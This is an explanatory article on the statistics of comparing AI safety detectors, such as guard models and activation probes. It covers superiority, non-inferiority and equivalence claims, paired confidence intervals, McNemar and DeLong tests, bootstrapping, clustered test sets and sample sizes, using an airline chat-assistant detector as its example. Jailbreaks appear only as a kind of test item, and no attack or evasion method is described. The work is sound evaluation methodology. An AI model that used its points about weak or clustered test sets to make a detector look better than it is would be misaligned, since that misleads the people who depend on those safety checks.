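# When one safety detector can be said to beat another: superiority, non-inferiority and the wording of comparisons

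## What "beats", "matches" and "is not worse" claim about two detectors

A safety detector assigns a safety score or verdict to an AI system's input, output or action. Companies use detectors to block requests to chat assistants for dangerous help, harmful answers from those assistants, and damaging actions by AI agents. Some detectors are guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or harmful. Others are activation probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) instead of its text. A general-purpose language model instructed to judge safety can also serve as a detector.

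Safety detectors differ a lot in price and speed, so the people who build or buy them often compare them. They usually describe the result by saying that the new detector beats the old one, matches it, or is no worse. Each claim is about how the two detectors would perform on all messages of some kind, but the evidence is always a test on only some of those messages. Medical statisticians have faced the same problem for decades when comparing new treatments with old ones, and most of the rules below come from them.

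### Scoring one detector, then two

Suppose an airline's website has a chat assistant, and a detector scores every message between 0 and 1 before the assistant responds. "Can I change my seat?" scores close to 0, and "How do I get a blade through the scanner?" scores close to 1. A harmless question about knitting needles in hand luggage scores somewhere in between. The airline has to pick a threshold, say 0.5, and the assistant refuses any message that scores above it.

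To test the detector, the airline collects 1,000 messages that its staff have labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless. If the detector flags 850 of the harmful ones, its detection rate is 85%. If it also flags 40 of the harmless ones, its false positive rate is 4%. Both rates depend on the threshold. If the airline lowers the threshold to 0.3, the detector will flag more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. The threshold and the two rates it gives are together called the detector's operating point.

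The false positive rate matters a great deal when harmful messages are rare, as they usually are. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on automated security checking, gives the example of a checker that accepts 90% of correct findings and 1% of incorrect ones. If only 1% of findings are correct, only about 48% of those it accepts are correct. The airline's detector, which flags 85% of harmful messages and 4% of harmless ones, does worse. If 1% of 100,000 messages are harmful, it flags 850 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 3,960 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only about 18% of its flags are right.

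Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful message scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two detectors with the same AUROC can still have quite different detection rates at the false positive rate an airline can accept.

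Now a vendor offers the airline a second detector. The new detector is the candidate, and the one in use is the comparator. In a fair test, the airline runs both on the same messages and calculates the paired gap, which is the candidate's score minus the comparator's. For false positive rates, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed so that a positive gap still favours the candidate. Suppose the candidate flags 870 of the 1,000 harmful messages and the comparator flags 850. Both flag 831 of them and both miss 111. The other 58 are discordant items, which one detector gets right and the other gets wrong. Only the candidate flags 39 of these, and only the comparator flags the other 19. The gap of +2 percentage points comes entirely from those 58 messages.

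A different sample of 1,000 messages would have given a slightly different gap, and the confidence interval is a range around the gap that allows for this. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, explains that if the experiment were repeated many times, roughly 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that any single interval contains the true value. For the airline's test, the standard calculation, which the next section sets out, gives an interval of about +0.5 to +3.5 points. This interval allows for chance differences in which messages were sampled, but not for next year's messages being of a different kind.

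### What each verdict has to rule out

A statistical test supports a claim by rejecting its opposite, the null hypothesis, when the data make that opposite implausible. A confidence interval combines the results of many such tests. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that one can build the interval by collecting every hypothetical value that the test would not reject. The data rule out any gap between the detectors that lies outside the interval, at the chosen level of confidence.

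Most of the verdicts also require a margin, which is the largest loss the user would accept. Somebody has to set it before seeing the results. Suppose the airline would accept losing up to 2 points of detection rate in exchange for a cheaper or faster detector. The verdicts are then as follows.

- Superiority means that the candidate is better. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is zero or negative, and the data reject it when the whole interval lies above zero.
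- Non-inferiority means that the candidate may be worse, but by less than the margin. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is -2 or lower. The data reject it when the whole interval lies above -2.
- Equivalence means that the two differ by less than the margin in either direction. The null hypothesis has two halves, a gap of -2 or lower and a gap of +2 or higher, and the data have to reject both. That happens when the whole interval lies between -2 and +2.
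- A result is unresolved when the interval supports neither superiority nor non-inferiority, and does not show the candidate to be worse either.

A candidate is worse when the whole interval lies below zero. *Null regions*, a paper on the logic of such tests, reduces all of this to a single rule, which allows a claim only if the interval lies entirely outside the values the claim has to exclude. Equivalence requires two tests, but Hemerik points out that they need no correction for multiple testing. The true gap cannot be both below -2 and above +2, so at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true and be wrongly rejected.

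Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, uses nearly the same set of verdicts to compare AI models that choose among written options, and also fixes a margin of 2 points of accuracy. Readers comparing the papers should check the signs, because Brom measures outcomes where larger is worse, so a good result has a negative gap.

The confidence level also varies. Two one-sided tests at the 5% level correspond to a 90% interval, and Brom judges equivalence on a 90% interval but non-inferiority on a 95% one. Krishnamachari uses 95% for both. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, reports that the European Medicines Agency has argued for 95% in both kinds of trial, partly for consistency. The choice can change the verdict. A 95% interval of [-2.2, +1.4] crosses -2, so it does not support non-inferiority. The 90%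 interval from the same data is about [-1.9, +1.1], which fits inside the margin on both sides. Under the mixed convention, the candidate is then equivalent to the comparator but not non-inferior to it, which makes no sense in plain English. Using 95% throughout avoids this but requires more data to show equivalence. All the intervals that follow are 95% intervals.

Each of these verdicts concerns one measure, but a detector has at least two that matter. In Krishnamachari's definition, one method Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and strictly better on at least one. Because measurements are uncertain, "at least as good" needs a margin, so dominance here means superiority on at least one measure that matters and non-inferiority on all the others. Brom calls an efficiency gain "clean" if the method is non-inferior on the outcome, saves some resource, and shows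 no significant increase in any other resource or error rate. If it does show such an increase, Brom calls the result a trade-off. The test for a clean gain is easier to pass than dominance, because an increase that the experiment measured too imprecisely to detect does not count against the method.

### Six intervals and one margin

Suppose the airline tests each of six candidates against its current detector on harmful messages, using the 2-point margin. The gaps are differences in detection rate, in percentage points.

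The interval from the example above, [+0.5, +3.5], lies wholly above zero, so the candidate is superior and therefore also non-inferior. The data are compatible with an improvement of anywhere from half a point to three and a half points.

With an interval of [-1, +3], the best estimate of the gap is +1 point, but the interval includes zero and small losses, so it does not show that the candidate is better. It excludes a loss of 2 points, so the candidate is non-inferior at that margin. The candidate is not shown to be equivalent, because a gain of more than 2 points is still possible.

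The interval [-1.5, +1.5] fits inside the margin on both sides, which shows equivalence, and this is what "matches" should mean. Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* that a margin is necessary because only an infinite sample could show that two treatments are exactly equal. Krishnamachari gives an example of good wording, in which a lightweight scheduling program matches a heavier one within 2% on delay while using 40% less computing. The interval on the difference in delay is -1.1% to +1.4%, and the saving has its own interval.

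The odd case is [-1.8, -0.2]. The interval is entirely below zero, so the candidate is worse, but it is also entirely above -2, so the candidate is non-inferior. By the definition, it is also equivalent. These claims are consistent because they have different null hypotheses, and the data reject all of them. The candidate catches fewer harmful messages, but the shortfall is smaller than the loss the airline had said it would accept. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide to testing for the absence of an effect, describes this kind of interval as showing a difference that is neither zero nor meaningful.

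Oczkowski (2014), in *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials*, thinks such results are unlikely except in very large studies, because the interval has to be so narrow, but Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, found three among 182 comparisons from non-inferiority trials in the five leading general medical journals. In one of them, targeted radiotherapy for breast cancer had a local recurrence rate 0.7 points higher than whole-breast radiotherapy, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.4 and a margin of 2.5. Under the usual reporting guidelines this counts as non-inferior, and a reader who saw only that word would not learn that the new treatment did worse. Such cases may well be more common in detector tests than in medicine, because labelling a message costs far less than enrolling a patient. If the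 two detectors disagree about as often as in the airline's first test, an interval as narrow as [-1.8, -0.2] requires about 3,500 harmful messages.

With an interval of [-4, +4], the result is unresolved, because the candidate might be anywhere from 4 points worse to 4 points better. An interval of [-6, -3] lies entirely below -2, so the candidate is worse by more than the airline would accept.

| 95% interval on the gap | What it supports, with a margin of 2 points | Wording it permits |
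|---|---|---|
| [+0.5, +3.5] | Superiority, and so non-inferiority | "beats" or "outperforms" |
| [-1, +3] | Non-inferiority only | "is not worse by more than 2 points" |
| [-1.5, +1.5] | Equivalence, and so non-inferiority | "matches within 2 points" |
| [-1.8, -0.2] | Worse, yet non-inferior and equivalent | "is slightly worse, by less than 2 points" |
| [-4, +4] | Unresolved | "could not be told apart" |
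| [-6, -3] | Worse by more than the margin | "is worse" |

Other results are possible besides these six. An interval of [-5, -1] shows that the candidate is worse but not whether the loss exceeds the margin. The medical guidelines call this inconclusive, though "worse, by an amount not yet clear" would describe it better. Aberegg and colleagues found 15 such comparisons. The new treatment was significantly worse in 22 of the 182 comparisons overall, and the guidelines allowed the label "inferior" in four. An interval of [-3, +1] is unresolved for the candidate, but the same result is [-1, +3] in favour of the comparator. As Axelsson notes, some results that look inconclusive do show the established option to be non-inferior to the new one. An interval of [+0.3, +1.6] justifies "beats", but the gain is smaller than any the airline had said it cared about, which is one reason to print the interval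 beside the verb.

A claim that one detector beats another also has to name the measure and the test set. Krishnamachari, comparing two scheduling methods, argues that "SRPT is better" is not a testable hypothesis because no experiment could falsify it, whereas a claim about mean delay under a stated workload can be falsified. Naming the measure matters for detectors because anyone can raise a detection rate by lowering a threshold. Suppose the candidate that flagged 870 harmful messages to the comparator's 850 also flagged 90 harmless ones to the comparator's 40. It beats the comparator on detection rate but has a worse false positive rate, and the airline's customers will mainly notice the false positives. Calling a detector "better" without naming a measure ought to mean that it dominates the other, and any weaker claim should name its measure.

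The interval only covers messages like those in the test set. A detector that does better on blunt questions in English may do worse on Portuguese ones, or on jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get round a model's refusals. The airline could act on a sentence such as "On 1,000 harmful English messages from last year's logs, with each detector at its vendor's default threshold, the candidate flagged 2 percentage points more than the detector in use (95% interval 0.5 to 3.5)."

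### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

An interval that contains zero is not enough to show that two detectors perform alike, and assuming that it is enough is the most common mistake in this area. Three of the six intervals contain zero ([-1, +3], [-1.5, +1.5] and [-4, +4]), but a different verb is correct for each, and "matches" is correct for only one.

A superiority test tries to reject the hypothesis of no advantage. If it fails, then in Hemerik's account the researcher has not shown that hypothesis to be true, and makes no claim at all. The test may have failed because there is no difference or because it was too weak to find one, and the result alone does not show which. Axelsson adds that a larger study does not remove this difficulty in principle, because one can always reply that a still larger one would have found a difference.

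Suppose a candidate catches 4 points fewer harmful messages than the comparator. On a test with 100 harmful messages, the comparator might catch 7 that the candidate misses, and the candidate 3 that the comparator misses. The interval for the difference is then about [-10, +2] points, which contains zero, so the vendor can truthfully write that there was no significant difference. On 1,000 messages with the same proportions, the interval shrinks to about [-5.9, -2.1], and the candidate is worse by more than the margin. If "no significant difference" were enough for "matches", the easiest way to claim a match with a strong detector would be to test on very few messages.

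Equivalence testing removes this incentive by reversing the burden of proof. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends a procedure to psychologists in which the null hypothesis is that a difference large enough to matter exists, and the researcher has to collect enough data to reject it. A small, noisy test therefore makes it harder to claim that two detectors perform alike.

*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of studies of remote health care, gives two reasons why a failed superiority test cannot establish non-inferiority. The sample may be too small, or the study may lack assay sensitivity, meaning that it could not have detected a real difference. For detectors, a lack of assay sensitivity can spoil even a proper equivalence test. Suppose every harmful message in the test set explicitly asks for a bomb recipe. A good detector and a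 mediocre one will both flag 99% of them, and the interval on the gap will be very narrow and fit well inside the margin. "Matches within 2 points on explicit requests" is then correct, but the test provides almost no evidence about disguised requests, and adding more messages of the same kind would not change that.

Writers also tend to overstate unresolved results when they summarize them. Axelsson calls this "spin" in medicine, where an inconclusive trial is presented as though it supported non-inferiority or even equivalence. The phrase "could not be told apart" can also mislead, because a hurried reader may take it to mean "are the same". Including the size of the test makes it safer, as in "could not be told apart on 100 harmful messages".

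### The case against verdicts, and why verbs need a rule anyway

Many statisticians would object to the whole scheme. In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane and colleagues (2017) want researchers in the biomedical and social sciences to drop threshold verdicts as their default. They would keep the p-value (the probability of data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true), but treat it as continuous and weigh it alongside the quality of the design, earlier findings, and real-world costs and benefits. They count confidence intervals among the reforms that leave the problem unresolved. Two years later, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane made a similar case in *Nature*, with more than 800 signatories. EASE's *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019) summarizes for science editors their proposal to retire statistical significance, stop treating intervals as categorical,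 and rename them "compatibility intervals".

Critics of these labels object that a negligible difference can change the verdict. Suppose the gap between one candidate and the comparator has an interval of [-1.9, +1.7], and the gap for another candidate has an interval of [-2.1, +1.5]. The two estimates differ by 0.2 points, well within the noise, but under the rules above the first candidate matches the comparator within 2 points and the second is unresolved. The critics think the honest course is to report the gap and its interval and let readers judge.

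A Bayesian variant would report the probability that the gap is negligible. It combines the data with a prior, which states how plausible each gap was before the test. With a flat prior, which favours no gap over any other, the probability that the true gap lies within 2 points is about 97% for the first candidate and 96% for the second, so the sharp difference between their verdicts disappears. For the unresolved interval [-4, +4], the same calculation gives about 67%, which is more useful than "not significant". *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* addresses the same three questions using the Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data.

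The reply is that the airline has to decide whether to switch detectors, and 96% does not settle that. Amstat News' *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021), written by a group that the president of the American Statistical Association convened, says: "Thresholds are helpful when actions are required." It adds that anyone who needs a threshold should define it explicitly, based on the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) similarly argues that it may be unwise to give decision makers only an interval. Reporting only the interval also still involves an arbitrary choice. As *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) observes, the interval's width depends on a confidence level that someone picked.

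For claims about detectors, the strongest reason to state a rule for verdicts seems to be that authors who object to verdicts still have to describe the comparison in their abstracts. An author who reports an interval of [-2.1, +1.5] in a table and writes "matches" in the summary has applied a threshold without stating it, and most readers will act on the summary. Whatever the objection's merits for science in general, it gives no reason to prefer an unstated rule to one that readers can check.

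The critics are right about two things. A claim that one detector "beats" or "matches" another should always come with the gap and its interval, so that a reader can recognize a near miss. The margin also has to mean something to the person who will bear the loss. Brom says that the 2-point margin in that audit reflects what a test on 2,000 items can resolve, "not by a cost", and advises callers for whom a wrong action has serious consequences to use a smaller one. If an airline used the same 2 points without asking how many extra blade questions that would let through, its verdict would be as arbitrary as the critics fear.

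## How the interval on a paired gap is computed

A gap of 1.5 points can justify "beats" on one test set but no comparative claim on another, because the intervals around it differ in width. Anyone who has both detectors' verdicts can calculate the width for a gap between two detection rates by counting items.

### From discordant items to an interval

Suppose the airline tests another candidate against its current detector on 1,000 harmful messages, with these results.

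| | Comparator flags | Comparator misses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flags | 900 | 40 |
| Candidate misses | 25 | 35 |

The candidate's detection rate is 94.0% and the comparator's is 92.5%. Of the N = 1,000 messages, only the candidate flags b = 40 and only the comparator flags c = 25.

Now give each message a value of +1 if only the candidate flags it, -1 if only the comparator does, and 0 if the two agree. The average of these values is the gap:

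gap = (b - c) / N = 15 / 1,000 = 1.5 points

The standard error is the typical amount by which this average would vary from one sample of 1,000 messages to another. For any average of independent values, it is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of N. Squaring turns every +1 and -1 into 1, so the average squared value is (b + c)/N. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which is (b + c)/N - (b - c)²/N². Dividing by N and taking the square root gives:

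standard error = √(b + c - (b - c)²/N) / N

For the airline's candidate this is √64.775 / 1,000, or 0.80 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the gap, because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The half-width is about 1.6 points, which gives an interval of [-0.1, +3.1]. The candidate caught 15 more harmful messages than the comparator, but the interval includes zero, so it cannot be said to beat the comparator. It is non-inferior with a 2-point margin. The candidate from the airline's first test, with b = 39 and c = 19, could be said to beat the comparator because it had fewer discordant messages and they were split more unevenly.

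The same formula works for false positive rates, where b is the number of harmless messages that only the comparator flags and c is the number that only the candidate flags.

A common mistake is to calculate the standard error as though each detector had been tested on its own sample. The variance of a single yes-or-no result is p(1 - p), where p is the detection rate. That gives 0.0564 for the candidate and 0.0694 for the comparator, and adding the two leads to a half-width of about 2.2 points instead of 1.6. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives the missing term. The variance of a paired gap is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two detectors tend to be right on the same messages. Here the covariance is the share of messages that both detectors flag minus the share they would both flag if their verdicts were unrelated,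 or 0.900 - 0.940 × 0.925 = 0.0305. Subtracting twice that from 0.1258 leaves 0.0648, which matches the figure from the discordant counts. Pairing helps because an unusually hard sample of messages lowers both detection rates, and most of that effect cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

A reader who has only the two detection rates cannot calculate the paired interval but can put limits on its width. With rates of 94.0% and 92.5% on 1,000 messages, the gap is 1.5 points. If the candidate flagged everything the comparator flagged and 15 more, there would be 15 discordant messages and the half-width would be about 0.75 points. If the two detectors never missed the same message, there would be 135 discordant messages and the half-width would be about 2.3 points. The same rates are therefore compatible with either a clear win or an unresolved comparison, which is a good reason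 for authors to publish b and c.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses the same two counts to test only whether the gap is zero. It ignores the messages on which the detectors agree. If the two true detection rates are equal, a discordant message is equally likely to have been caught by either detector, so the discordant messages should split like tosses of a fair coin. In 65 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 comes up about 8.2% of the time. This is the exact p-value, and it is above the usual 5% threshold.

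Most textbooks give an approximation, (b - c)²/(b + c). A value above 3.84 rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Here it is 225/65, or 3.46, with a p-value of 6.3%. For the airline's first candidate it is 400/58, or 6.9, with a p-value below 1%.

The exact test is conservative when there are few discordant items, because they can split in only a few ways. A variant called mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value in the example from 8.2% to 6.4%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared the two in simulated tests of 20 to 100 items. At a nominal 5% level, McNemar's test rejected a true null hypothesis 1.0% of the time and the mid-p version 1.9%. The mid-p version detected 33% of real differences, compared with 28% for McNemar's test, so Arawjo recommends it for small tests.

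Neither version can support "matches" or "is not worse", because both test only for a gap of zero. To test for non-inferiority, Hong and colleagues add the margin to the gap before dividing by the standard error. In the example, this gives (1.5 + 2)/0.80, or about 4.4, which is above the required 1.96. Checking whether the whole interval lies above -2 gives the same answer.

### DeLong's method for AUROC

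AUROC needs a different calculation because it is an average over pairs of messages, and the pairs are not independent. One harmful message with an unusually low score ranks below many harmless messages, so it puts many pairs in the wrong order at once. In 1988 DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published a method that accounts for this by working with single messages instead of pairs.

This example reuses the six messages from the earlier AUROC example, with the detector there as the candidate. It scores the three harmful messages 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the harmless ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the comparator scores the same harmful messages 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, and the same harmless ones 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1.

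1. For each harmful message, find the share of harmless messages that score lower, counting ties as half. The candidate's shares are 1, 1 and 2/3, and the comparator's are 1, 1/3 and 1. Their averages, 8/9 and 7/9, are the two AUROCs.
2. For each harmless message, find the share of harmful messages that score higher. The candidate's shares are 2/3, 1 and 1, and the comparator's are 2/3, 2/3 and 1. The averages are the same two AUROCs.
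3. Subtract the comparator's share from the candidate's, message by message. The differences are 0, 2/3 and -1/3 for the harmful messages, and 0, 1/3 and 0 for the harmless ones.
4. Take the sample variance of each set of differences and divide it by the number of messages in that set. The sum of the two results is the variance of the AUROC gap, and its square root is the standard error.

The gap is 0.11 and the standard error is 0.31, so the interval runs from about -0.50 to +0.73. Six messages are too few to support any conclusion, and the normal approximation is poor with so few, but the steps are the same for six thousand. The pairing happens in step 3. If both detectors do badly on the same messages, the differences are small and so is the standard error.

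### The paired bootstrap

Many comparisons use a measure with no convenient formula for the interval, such as the detection rate when each detector's threshold is set to give a 1% false positive rate. The bootstrap instead estimates the interval by repeatedly resampling the test set.

1. Draw 1,000 messages at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some messages will appear several times and about 37% will not appear at all.
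2. Calculate the measure for both detectors on this same draw, and subtract.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Sort the gaps. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Both detectors have to be scored on the same draw. With separate draws, the interval in the airline's example would widen to the unpaired 2.2 points on either side. If the comparison is at a fixed false positive rate, step 2 should also reset each detector's threshold using the harmless messages in the draw, because the original thresholds were set using the test data.

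Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, used this method to compare two ways of spotting a language model's wrong answers to mathematics problems. One was the model's own judgement of its answer, and the other was an activation probe that took its input from the same judging step. They drew 2,000 resamples and re-ranked the answers in each one. For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, on a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC gap was -0.015 with an interval from -0.048 to +0.017, so the comparison was unresolved. But when each method could send only 5% of answers for review, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors, and the paired interval excluded zero. They prove that AUROC depends on the average share of errors caught across all possible review budgets, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. An author can use the bootstrap to compute an interval for the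 measure that the user will depend on.

The number of resamples also matters. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, compared systems that recognize people by face, voice or iris, and drew 200 resamples. With 200, only five gaps lie beyond each end of the interval, so the ends are somewhat noisy. Drawing more resamples reduces this noise and takes only more computing time.

### Why overlapping intervals settle nothing

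One detector can be superior to another even when their separate intervals overlap. The airline's first candidate has a detection rate of 87%, with an interval from 84.9% to 89.1%. The comparator's rate is 85%, with an interval from 82.8% to 87.2%. These intervals overlap by more than 2 points, and each contains the other detector's estimate, but the paired interval on the gap is [+0.5, +3.5], so the candidate is superior. Papers often print a separate interval for each detector and leave readers to check for overlap, and a reader who does so here may well conclude wrongly that the two can't be told apart.

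To see why, write s₁ and s₂ for the standard errors of the two detection rates. The separate intervals extend 1.96 × s₁ and 1.96 × s₂ from their centres, so they fail to overlap only if the gap is larger than 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂). The paired interval excludes zero as soon as the gap is larger than 1.96 times its own standard error. That standard error is √(s₁² + s₂² - 2rs₁s₂), where r is the correlation between the two detectors' results. It can never exceed s₁ + s₂, and would reach that only if r were -1, so that one detector succeeded exactly where the other failed. Separate intervals that do not overlap therefore always imply a paired interval that excludes zero. The reverse does not hold, because detectors tested on the same messages usually have a positive r and the paired standard error is then much smaller than s₁ + s₂. (Strictly, this applies to intervals of the form "estimate plus or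 minus 1.96 standard errors". Other kinds can produce rare exceptions in borderline cases.)

In the example with rates of 94.0% and 92.5%, the separate intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of 3.1 points, while the paired interval would exclude zero at 1.6. Arawjo describes checking whether error bars overlap as a common way to pick the best model, and comments that it "does not answer the question". Gulati and Wunder print separate intervals for some detection rates but never use them to compare detectors. When a published ranking gives only separate intervals, a reader can trust the differences between detectors whose intervals are far apart, but cannot judge the rest.

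Ahmed and Imtiaz's results pass even the strict version. Of two face-recognition systems, FaceNet had the higher AUROC, but ArcFace recognized more genuine matches when the threshold allowed only one false match in 1,000. The separate intervals did not overlap on either measure. That would settle both comparisons if the intervals were wide enough, but there is some reason to doubt that they were.

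### What makes an interval too narrow

All the calculations so far treat the items as independent. The face test of Ahmed and Imtiaz contained 59,489 pairs of photographs showing the same person, but these came from only 1,680 people. Their voice test contained 310,095 pairs of recordings from 40 speakers. The bootstrap drew individual pairs as though they were independent. A speaker with an unusual voice will be hard to recognize in thousands of pairs, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Drawing whole speakers, with all their pairs, would avoid this.

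Tests of safety detectors have the same problem when they include many versions of each source prompt, such as rewordings or different jailbreaks wrapped around it. Suppose the airline's 1,000 messages were 100 questions, each reworded in ten ways, and that the +1, 0 and -1 values of two versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the gap is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what the formula gives. The 1,000 messages carry about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the first candidate's interval widens from [+0.5, +3.5] to about [-1.5, +5.5], so it can no longer be called superior.

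Hong and colleagues use a standard error that allows for such clusters without assuming anything about the correlation inside them. For the gap between two detection rates, the first step is to sum the values within each source question and subtract the overall gap multiplied by the number of messages from that question. The standard error is then 1/N times the square root of the sum of the squared results over all questions. If every question has only one message, this is the formula derived above.

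In their simulations, each test set had 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 observations. When observations within a cluster were strongly correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true value only about 20% to 40% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the clusters contained it 91% to 96% of the time, with the lowest figures at 50 clusters. The simulations measured the score of a single model. Ignoring clusters may affect the interval on a paired gap less, because difficulty that both detectors share cancels out. The interval will still be too narrow when one detector recognizes a whole family of prompts that the other does not, as could easily happen if its developers trained it on a particular jailbreak. The correction also helps little when there are very few clusters, as in a test of 1,000 jailbreaks built from five templates, which for this purpose is closer to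 a test of five items.

Small samples cause a different failure. If the detectors disagree on 6% of messages, a test with 15 messages has about a 40% chance of including none of those disagreements. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and the interval [0, 0], which misses the true gap unless that gap is exactly zero. The bootstrap does the same, because it can only redraw messages on which the detectors agreed. Arawjo measured how often nominal 95% intervals on paired gaps contained the true value. The data were synthetic sets, including some deliberately extreme cases, and small subsets of real benchmarks, for which the full benchmark's result was taken as the truth.

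| Items | Bootstrap, synthetic data | Bootstrap, real benchmarks | Bonett–Price, synthetic data | Bonett–Price, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.9% | 83.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| 30 | 76.4% | 91.0% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 82.8% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 88.6% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The Bonett–Price interval is the paired formula with one extra discordant item added to each side, so that b, c and N become b + 1, c + 1 and N + 2. With 15 messages and no disagreements, it gives about -16 to +16 points instead of [0, 0]. With the airline's 1,000 messages, the adjustment changes the half-width by only about 0.02 points. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals on fewer than 100 items. The benchmark figures suggest that this is a little strict for 80 or 90 ordinary items, but the Bonett–Price interval takes no extra work, so there is little reason to risk using a bootstrap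 interval.

When researchers fit a detector themselves, such as an activation probe, training adds another source of variation. Gulati and Wunder trained their probe, froze it and then resampled the test items, and they warn that their intervals "do not include fitting variability". When they trained with different random seeds, the AUROC varied with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.014, depending on the model and dataset. That is not negligible compared with their smallest AUROC win, a gap of 0.030 with an interval from 0.001 to 0.063, although they reduced the variation by averaging five training runs into one probe.

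They report this variation separately, and argue that merging it with the test interval would answer neither of two questions. An airline buying one finished detector needs to know whether that detector is better, and the frozen interval addresses this. A researcher who writes that probes beat judges is making a claim about a way of building detectors. The frozen interval is too narrow for that claim, because someone who follows the same recipe will get a different probe. Finding out how much too narrow would require repeated training, preferably on different training sets.

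Wrong labels are harder to notice because they shift the interval instead of narrowing it. Test sets for detectors often use a language model to label which items are harmful. Arawjo found that when a language model does the scoring in an experiment, ordinary statistical tests on its raw scores produce too many false findings. For yes-or-no scores, closer agreement with human raters reduced the problem but did not remove it. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. Adding more machine-labelled items narrows the interval but leaves the gap biased. The remedy is to have people label a random subset, estimate the model's bias from it and correct the result.

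### How many harmful messages a test needs

The standard error also tells an evaluator how large a test should be. Suppose the candidate is exactly as good as the comparator, and the airline wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of showing that it is non-inferior. To succeed, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above minus the margin. When the true gap is zero, the measured gap is higher than -0.84 standard errors in 80% of samples. The margin therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With a true gap of zero, the standard error is √(q/N), where q is the share of discordant items, and this gives:

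N = 2.80² × q / margin²

If 6% of items are discordant, a 2-point margin requires about 1,200 harmful messages and a 1-point margin about 4,700. The number of messages needed quadruples when the margin is halved and doubles when the share of discordant items doubles. These figures are for a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, which corresponds to the lower end of a 95% interval. Showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 1,600 messages, because both ends of the interval have to fall within the margin.

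The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed true gap, because the general formula from Hong and colleagues divides by the square of the sum of the margin and that gap. If the candidate is half a point worse, the 2-point margin requires about 2,100 messages instead of 1,200, and if it is half a point better, about 750 are enough. Hong and colleagues checked the formula on simulated data with clusters, using the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. With a margin of 0.01, the formula gave 7,200 observations in 72 clusters for 80% power, and the simulated tests succeeded 80.2% of the time. But they had estimated the variance from a pilot sample of 2,000 clusters. An evaluator with a small pilot will have a much rougher estimate and should add some items to allow for it.

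Only harmful messages count towards these totals. If 1% of the airline's messages are harmful, finding 1,200 of them by random sampling requires labelling about 120,000 messages. The false positive rate needs a separate calculation, which can call for a larger sample. If the detectors disagree on 3% of harmless messages and the margin is half a percentage point, the test needs about 9,400 harmless messages, though these are easy to find.

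Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, plans a much smaller test comparing two classifiers that predict when an AI system's advice to doctors, lenders or lawyers departs from policy or evidence. The candidate would receive a short structured summary of each exchange, and the comparator would receive the full text. The margin is 0.05 in AUROC. Tempest-Walters calculates that about 500 exchanges in each field would give 80% power, or about 800 if the classifiers perform worse than expected. The calculation assumes AUROCs near 0.80, a correlation of 0.80 between them, and departures in 30% of exchanges.

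About 150 of the 500 exchanges would then be positive cases, compared with the 1,200 harmful messages in the airline's calculation. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the plan's wide margin explains most of the difference. With 6% of items discordant, a 5-point margin on the detection rate would require only about 190 harmful messages. The plan also uses a one-sided 5% test, which requires about a fifth fewer exchanges than the 2.5% level used here.

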